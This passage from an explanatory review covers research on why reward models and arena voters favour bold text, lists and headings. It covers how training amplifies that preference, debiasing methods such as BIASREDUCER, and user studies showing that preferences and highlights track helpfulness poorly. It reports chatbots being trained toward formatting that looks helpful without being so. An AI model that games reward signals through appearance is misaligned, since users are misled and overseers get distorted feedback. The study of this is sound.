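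Actual training runs also show amplification, though less of it. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, had reward models score five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained Google's Gemma 2 to favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. With the reward model GRM, the higher-scoring answer had more bold text in 65% of the pairs where the amounts differed. After training, Gemma's answers averaged 21.2 bold markers, up from 14.8. A bold phrase normally needs a marker at each end, so bold phrases rose from about 7 per answer to about 11.

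Answers also became 16% longer, but the number of markers grew by 43%, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. Some of it may have come from a preference for better answers that happened to contain more bold text.

Zhang and colleagues also found that formatting increased more when the chatbot kept producing new answers for the reward model to score than when it learned from one fixed set. Each round starts from a chatbot that already formats more, and training can increase the formatting further. One round of training on new answers to 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as training on a fixed set three times as large.

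### Can developers reduce the preference?

In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, deleting formatted answers from the training data to reduce the preference for formatting meant discarding 57% of the pairs, and the resulting reward model was less accurate.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, kept the data and changed the training. They added a small second network that uses the reward model's internal representation of two answers to predict how the answers differ in format. Training penalises the reward model when these predictions are accurate, so it has to predict people's preferences from other information. On data with planted biases, this reduced the preference for bold from 89.0% to 51.2% and for lists from 92.5% to 52.0%. On a standard benchmark, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 93.0% for ordinary chat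 but rose by between six and nine points for harder chat, safety and reasoning.

This is the strongest result on formatting itself, but the researchers knew exactly which bias they had introduced. Real preferences for formatting may be partly justified and harder to separate from the quality of an answer.

Other methods edit a reward model after it has been trained. Shinoda and colleagues looked for neurons whose activity rose or fell with features such as length and the amount of bold text, and fixed those neurons at their typical values. They compared this with a much cruder method, subtracting 0.001 points from the score for each character in the answer. The table shows the results of training Gemma with each version. Before this training, Gemma used 14.8 bold markers per answer.

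| Reward model | Correction | Pairs in which the preferred answer had more bold | Bold markers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 65.3% | 21.2 |
| GRM | Neurons fixed | 65.0% | 20.1 |
| GRM | Length penalty | 55.4% | 18.3 |
| FsfairX | None | 67.1% | 18.6 |
| FsfairX | Neurons fixed | 68.3% | 18.4 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 59.3% | 15.3 |

Fixing the neurons had little effect on bold text. The length penalty had a much larger effect, even though it doesn't measure formatting, because long answers tend to contain more bold text. With GRM, the penalty also lowered Gemma's win rate on a benchmark of general questions from 57% to 50%. But GPT-4 Turbo judged that benchmark, and in the earlier test it chose bold text 89.5% of the time, so some of the apparent loss in quality may just reflect its preference for long, formatted answers.

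Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edited only the last step of a reward model, which multiplies a list of internal values *h* by a list of weights *w* to produce the score. They found the direction *c* in which the internal values tend to move as an attribute such as length or formatting increases, then reduced the weights along it:

$$w' = w - \lambda \, \frac{w \cdot c}{c \cdot c} \, c$$

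If λ is 1, moving along *c* no longer changes the score. The researchers chose λ separately for each attribute so that accuracy on ordinary preference data fell by no more than a set amount.

One of their tests used 1,000 arena votes in which people had rejected an answer that was at least 30% longer than its rival and had at least as much formatting. Five reward models agreed with these votes only 32.8% of the time on average. After editing, the models agreed 50.8% of the time, which is about chance. The low starting figure is partly due to the choice of votes, since a reward model that had correctly learned that people usually prefer longer, more formatted answers would do badly on a test made up entirely of exceptions. The test also combines length with formatting, so it can't show how much of the improvement relates to each. When the researchers used an edited reward model to train chatbots,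 they measured wordiness and flattery but not formatting.

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the more structured answer was labelled as worse. The preference for structure fell by about 10 percentage points, but disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. With only 100 pairs, that rise could be due to chance, but we would also expect it if the models had started with roughly the same preference for structure as the people they were supposed to imitate.

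## Do the answers that voters and reward models prefer help people more?

Preferences are a weak guide to which AI answers help people. In the most direct test so far, users and reward models did little better than chance at picking the more useful of two sets of instructions. But that test didn't vary formatting, and no published experiment seems to have tested how well readers understand the same AI answer with and without headings, bullets and bold text.

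### Two explanations for the preference

Suppose two models explain how to clean mould off a bathroom ceiling, and voters choose the answer with numbered steps and a bold warning to open a window. They may have chosen it because it looks organised and thorough. Or it may be the better answer, because the numbers could help someone on a ladder keep their place and the other answer may not mention the window.

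So voters may be rewarding appearance, or formatted answers may be more helpful because of their layout, their content or both. These possibilities predict different results:

| Situation | If voters reward appearance | If layout makes answers easier to use | If formatted answers have better content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, with and without formatting | Formatted version wins, but people do no better with it | Formatted version wins, and people do better with it | Neither version wins or helps more |
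| Different tasks | Formatted answers win even where layout has no use | They win mainly where people must search, compare or follow steps | They win where the models that format most know most |
| People vote after acting on the answer | Advantage shrinks | Advantage stays or grows | Advantage stays |

A vote between two versions with the same words can't show whether people prefer the formatted one because it looks better or because it is easier to use. Experimenters also have to test how well people use each version.

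Better content can't be the whole explanation, because people usually chose the more structured answer even when Bharadwaj and colleagues paired answers with nearly the same content. The French votes partly fit the ease-of-use prediction, since bold text was associated with winning when users asked for advice but not when they asked for translations. But voters may just expect bold text in a chatbot's advice and not in its translations.

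Zilinskas and colleagues compared the French arena's ranking with seven benchmarks that don't depend on arena votes, to see whether formatting goes with better content. If a liking for formatting only adds error to the ranking, adjusting for it should bring the ranking closer to the benchmark results. Instead, the correlation with the broadest benchmark, which covered 38 of the models, fell from 0.717 to 0.703, and the other six correlations also fell slightly. None of these changes was reliable, so the comparison doesn't show whether formatting only adds error or goes with better content. Models that format more do have higher arena ratings (*r* = 0.60), but those ratings come from the same votes, so the correlation could reflect either a liking for formatting or better content.

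### Plans people liked and plans that worked

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people and models can tell which instructions will help. They had four language models write pairs of plans for 300 maths and trivia questions. Each plan was a series of steps that led to the answer without revealing it. For example, if the question was where the first tsar was born, the first step could be to identify the first tsar.

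The 126 participants saw both plans and chose the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly. The researchers then gave each person one of the two at random. The steps appeared one at a time, and people had three minutes, with a calculator for maths or a web search for trivia. In total, they made 5,584 comparisons and used plans 4,388 times.

Nobody could try both plans for a question, because they would have known the answer the second time. That makes raw averages misleading if stronger participants happened to get one plan more often. The researchers therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which sets the chance of a correct answer at

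$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma(\theta - \beta)}}$$

Here θ is the person's skill, β is how hard the question is with that plan, and γ is how strongly success depends on skill. If θ is 0 and γ is 1, someone has a 73% chance of success with a plan whose β is −1, and a 50% chance with one whose β is 0. The researchers also estimated β using how long people took to answer correctly, and they counted the plan with the lower β as more helpful.

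They then checked how often different kinds of feedback identified that plan. Guessing would be right half the time:

| Basis for the prediction | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Plan that most users preferred | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Plan that GPT-4o preferred as an LLM judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Plan that each of six reward models preferred | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| Plan that helped an AI agent answer the question | 57.3% | 62.7% |

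With about 150 questions of each kind, the figures for users' preferences are not reliably better than guessing. The reward models did no better on trivia, where all six matched users' preferences more often than they matched what helped, as we would expect of models trained on preferences. In maths, only two of the six showed this pattern.

These percentages probably make preferences look worse than they are, because the researchers could only estimate which plan was more helpful. People used each plan about seven times on average. Suppose they succeed 80% of the time with one plan and 65% with the other. After seven attempts each, the better plan would have the better record only about 74% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. A perfect judge would score about 74%, and one who was right 62% of the time would score about 56%. The data on time would reduce this problem somewhat, but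 not remove it.

A second comparison avoids the problem. The researchers assigned plans at random, so they could compare people who got the plan they had chosen with people who got the one they had rejected. The two groups rarely differed in accuracy or speed. It is therefore also unlikely that people were good at choosing what suited them personally and that the majority's choice was wrong only for others.

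If the plans in most pairs were about equally useful, choosing between them could not matter much. Balepur and colleagues report that the better plan in each pair led to clearly better results than the worse one. But they sorted the plans by those same results, which would produce some difference even between identical plans. Participants also had little reason to choose carefully. The most accurate and fastest could win $50, but their choices didn't affect which plan they got.

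### What people missed when they chose

Five simple features of the plans, such as the number of steps and how many words they shared with the question, explained 12% to 14% of the variation in users' preferences. The same features explained 37% of the variation in models' preferences in maths and 58% in trivia. But they explained only about 5% of the variation in how much the plans helped people in trivia, and none in maths. Models therefore seem to rely on surface features more than people do.

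Users preferred plans with fewer steps, while models preferred trivia plans with more steps. The users were partly right, because trivia plans with fewer steps helped people more.

In maths, both users and models favoured plans with less varied wording. Balepur and colleagues think this is because repeated phrases such as "find x" and "find y" make a plan look structured. In one case, every user chose a plan of this kind, although it led to a wrong answer. The alternative was correct but ended with a pointless instruction to round the result.

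Other mistakes would have been hard to spot by reading. One question gave a basketball player's total points over 15 games and asked how many three-pointers she averaged. One plan was to use the totals for all 15 games and divide at the end, and the other was to work out the points for a single game first. Most people preferred the plan that used totals, perhaps because the method was familiar, but only 30% of those who used it succeeded, while everyone who used the other plan did. The researchers examined 100 failed attempts by people and AI agents and found that most came from carrying out a correct step badly.

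This is good evidence against assuming that people's preferences show what helps them, at least before they have tried it. It is much weaker evidence about formatting, because every plan was a series of steps rather than a paragraph, and the researchers didn't compare layouts. The preference for structured-looking plans concerned their wording. Maths and trivia questions also have a single right answer, unlike many requests for advice.

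### Highlighted answers are quicker to check

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) asked 63 students to decide whether AI answers to maths and reading questions were correct, with up to two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw coloured highlights on the key facts in the question and where the answer used them. The other group saw the same text without highlights.

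| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct answers that students judged correct | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers that students judged wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights cut checking time by about a quarter, but students who saw them accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% without highlights. With roughly 30 students in each group, the gain of about six points on correct answers could easily be due to chance, but the loss of 17 points on wrong answers is harder to dismiss as chance.

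Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve checking overall, because AI answers are usually right. If a share *c* of the answers is correct, students in the two groups would judge equally well when

$$84.5c + 54.8(1-c) = 78.8c + 72.2(1-c)$$

which gives a *c* of about 0.75. Highlights would therefore raise overall accuracy whenever the AI is right more than three-quarters of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, students would judge about 82% of answers correctly with highlights and 78% without.

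But overall accuracy is a poor measure of checking. If 100 out of 1,000 answers were wrong, someone who accepted every answer without reading it would be right 90% of the time and catch no mistakes. The students would accept about 45 of the wrong answers with highlights and 28 without. Which version is better depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A student practising sums might reasonably use highlights to save time, but a nurse checking a dose shouldn't.

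Highlights may mislead people because they show that an answer uses the facts in the question, which a wrong answer can do too. A student who sees that the numbers match those in the question may not check the arithmetic. Highlights could also draw attention away from an unmarked step that contains the error, as capitals drew attention away from ordinary type in the older experiment on printed text. Either effect would fit the appearance explanation, since the highlights made answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

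### A layout that helped people find errors

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result with bigger changes to the display. In the study, 125 people saw AI solutions to school maths problems in one of four formats. Each person had to judge ten solutions and identify the faulty step in any that were wrong.

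| Format | Errors detected | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 65 seconds |
| Highlighted text with a summary | 80.6% | 60 seconds |
| Lines of simplified code | 82.5% | 60 seconds |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 58 seconds |

The underlying reasoning was the same in all four formats, so this is one of the closest tests of whether layout helps people use AI answers. In this case, people preferred the diagram and also did best with it.

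It's unclear why colours went with better error detection here and worse detection in the other study. The reason may be that the new formats had buttons for moving through the solution, and the highlighted text and the diagram revealed only one step at a time. Having to find the faulty step may also have made people check each one. But 450 of the 500 solutions in the pool contained an error, so a format that merely made people more suspicious would have scored well. The experiment also didn't separate the effects of the buttons, the colours and the added summary.

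Both studies tested whether people could check an answer. Someone can spot a multiplication error without understanding why the solution uses multiplication, so better checking doesn't prove better comprehension.

### Can structure improve the judging itself?

People who compare answers for AI training have a harder reading task than people who use one answer, because they must keep track of two texts. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, tried to make this easier by breaking both answers into short claims. For instance, a sentence about an actor who has also written and directed two short films would become separate claims about acting, writing and directing. Their tool fades the claims that are less relevant to the question, draws lines between similar claims in the two answers, and keeps the full answers available.

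Each of 160 people made five comparisons with the tool and five with ordinary text. They picked the "right" answer 66.3% of the time with the tool and 61.6% without it, and took 18 seconds longer on average. The gain rose from 4.7 to 6.4 points after the researchers excluded those who were certain of their choices.

The improvement amounts to about one extra right choice in every 21 comparisons. More importantly, an answer counted as right if people had preferred it in an existing set of training data, so the tool made people agree more with earlier preferences, which isn't the same as choosing answers that help. If the earlier judges had favoured an answer for its appearance, choosing it would still count as right.

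The tool could still reduce the influence of formatting, because it lists both answers' claims in the same layout, so a voter can't favour one answer for its bullets. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether it does, and one participant warned that people may analyse the separate claims without reading either text as a whole. A list of claims can lose the reasons that connect them, as the invented argument about rents did when it became bullets. Shi and colleagues don't recommend the tool for judging coherence, tone or style.

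Even so, the study raises the possibility that headings and lists help voters find the differences between two answers and choose better, but don't help someone who has only one answer to read.

### Voting is a different task from using an answer

Users of the French arena *compar:IA* are unpaid, don't need an account, and nearly always write their own questions (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026). Many want to learn something or get advice, so some probably go on to use an answer. But they vote before anyone can find out whether it helped.

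The typical answer in the French votes is 691 tokens long, or perhaps 450 to 500 words. Reading two of them would take about four minutes at ordinary speeds. The records don't show how long people spent reading or whether they finished both answers, so some may have voted largely on appearance.

The conditions in which formatting clearly helped readers were different:

| In the experiments | In an arena |
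|---|---|
| Topic headings sped up searches through 2,700 words | Many answers are much shorter, and voters needn't find a particular fact |
| Headings and lists improved recall after the text was gone | Both answers are still on the screen when people vote |
| Question headings improved inferences about unfamiliar topics | Nobody tests what voters have understood |

These differences could lead arena voters to reward formatting that doesn't help and undervalue formatting that does. A missing "because" doesn't hurt voters who never have to explain the answer to anyone. But they also don't see the benefit of a heading that would help them remember a topic next week, or find a step again halfway through a repair.

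Balepur and colleagues' participants were in a similar position when they chose a plan. Unlike many arena voters, they knew exactly what they would use it for, but they still chose little better than chance. It is therefore doubtful that developers can learn which layout works best from votes cast straight after reading.

### The experiment that is still missing

Researchers already have suitable materials for a direct test. *SteerRM* (2026) describes pairs of AI answers, one formatted and the other with the same words but no formatting marks. The pairs cover chat, reasoning, maths and code, and a manual check of 50 pairs found no change in meaning. But the researchers made them to test reward models, and no 2026 study appears to have used pairs like these to test readers' comprehension.

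Two studies from 2026 come close to testing this. In *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), 18 graduate students read reasoning from several AI models as a debate, as a set of separate attempts with a count of votes, or as a diagram. They answered 79%, 82% and 82% of the comprehension questions correctly, respectively, and none of the differences was reliable. They rated the diagram as taking less effort than the separate attempts, by 0.9 points on a five-point scale. This again looks like a layout that feels easier without improving understanding, but with only 18 people the study could have missed a substantial difference. The three formats also contained different material, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of layout.

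*Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) is about the order of information in AI explanations and doesn't compare layouts, but its procedure would suit the missing experiment on formatting. Participants read an explanation for a recommendation. After the researchers take the explanation away, participants say whether they would accept the recommendation, answer two questions with right and wrong answers, and then rate how well they understood. Asking about acceptance first matters because the comprehension questions could draw attention to something people had overlooked. With pairs of answers that differ only in formatting, this procedure could show whether headings and bullets make people more willing to accept an answer, help them understand it, or do both.

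Zilinskas and colleagues predict that if people use formatting as a cue when they know little else about two models, adding or removing it should change their votes more after one question than after several. They also suggest recording scrolling and reading time to show whether the formatting guided people's reading or only their choice.
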